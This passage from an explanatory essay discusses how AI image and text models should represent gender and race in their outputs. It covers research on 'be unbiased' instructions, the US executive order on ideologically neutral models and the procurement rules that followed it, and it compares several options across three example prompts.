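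Adding an instruction to be unbiased usually made the results worse. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. This is worse than an unrepresentative picture, because the user asked a factual question and got a false answer. Wang and colleagues note that developers like such instructions partly because they don't have to work out what an unbiased answer would be.

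Prompts that instead encouraged models to recognise differences between groups also led them to treat groups differently where they shouldn't. The experiments used models from late 2024, and newer ones may apply such instructions more sensibly. But a developer who told a model always to match real shares would make the same kind of mistake as Google, in the other direction.

### The US order on neutral models

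The Gemini pictures had political consequences. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy a language model only if its developers built it according to two principles.

Truth-seeking requires a model to answer truthfully when asked for facts or analysis. It must give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is missing or conflicting. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be nonpartisan and not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can easily find out about them.

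The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" among the faults of DEI, and its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Yet it covers only models that produce text. In its December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to apply similar documentation requirements to image tools "where practicable".

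Vendors comply mainly by handing over documents. Agencies must ask for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, instructions for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests.

Both documents were still in force in late 2026, and agencies were writing their requirements into contracts. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include the principles in all new orders for language models. In June the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard clause. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the clause dropped an earlier draft's reference to DEI but kept the ban on favouring "ideological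 dogmas". On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates and a reminder that compliance is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

None of this determines which distribution a model should show. The truth-seeking principle covers a question about the share of engineers who are women, and it would rule out a Black George Washington in answer to a request for historical facts. But a request for a story about an engineer isn't a request for facts, so an agency can apply only the neutrality principle to it. To call a share manipulated under that principle, the agency needs a baseline to compare it with. The order doesn't specify one. The baseline could be the training data, the workforce or the model's output before tuning, and these often differ. A developer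 who adjusts a model to match BLS figures has also deliberately changed how it represents the sexes.

The exception for disclosure gives vendors even more room. A company could presumably show equal numbers of male and female engineers if it said so in its documentation, much as Tene and Polonetsky would let companies run policy-directed algorithms if they labelled them. The exception is sensible, but it means the government has left the choice of target to vendors and asked them to disclose it.

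The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute critical of the order, objected that companies would have to satisfy each agency's own definition of neutrality, and predicted censorship and less reliable AI. The paperwork that followed looks milder than the Center predicted, but the objection is still partly valid on points the rules don't cover. If a model gives one official ten stories about engineers, five of them women, and gives another official ten in which the engineers are all men, both officials could report a violation without being able to say what number of women would have been right.

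### Three prompts

The options are easier to judge when applied to particular requests. In the table, one nurse in eight is again assumed to be a man, and the third request comes from a girl.

| Option | "A nurse" (eight pictures) | "A US senator in 1850" | "Draw my future career" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate | Eight women | White men | A job that mostly women do |
| Match the workforce | Seven women, one man | White men | Jobs in proportion to those women hold now |
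| Equal split | Four women, four men | Half women, which is false | Every job equally often |
| Match residents | About four of each | About half women, which is false | No guidance, since the person shown is the girl herself |
| Minimum visibility | At least one man | At least one woman, which is false | At least one job that few women do |
| Ask the user | "What is the picture for?" | Nothing to ask | "What do you enjoy?" |
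| State the target | "Sample of US nurses" | "The Senate in 1850" | A caption doesn't help her choose |

A user who asks for a picture of "a nurse" hasn't said what it is for, and the right output depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to show patients who they will meet should use pictures that match its staff. If it is trying to recruit men, it has good reason to show a higher proportion of men than it employs. When a tool can draw several pictures at once, a sensible default is to offer both women and men, which departs from the workforce share but lets the user choose. Many will pick a woman anyway, since participants in Kay and colleagues' study tended to choose whichever sex was more common in the job.

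The senator case is much simpler. Every member of the Senate in 1850 was a white man, so adding women gives a false picture. The relevant share is that of the period, as with the boardroom of 1955. A novelist who wants an alternative history can ask for one. Google's apology, Wan and colleagues' measurements and the executive order all support the same answer here.

When a girl asks a system to "draw my future career", it already knows who is in the picture and has to choose the job. The nearest equivalent to women's share of engineers is then engineers' share of working women, which is a very different number. Nearly all speech pathologists are women, for example, but only a tiny fraction of women are speech pathologists. Choosing a job in proportion to what women do now would show her other people's careers, many of them chosen decades ago under different conditions. An equal split across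 jobs would be no better, because she would be as likely to see herself as a lighthouse keeper as a teacher. Asking about her interests takes a few seconds and produces a more useful picture than any distribution could. If she asked instead which job she was most likely to have at 40, she would be asking for a forecast, and an honest answer would include the employment figures.
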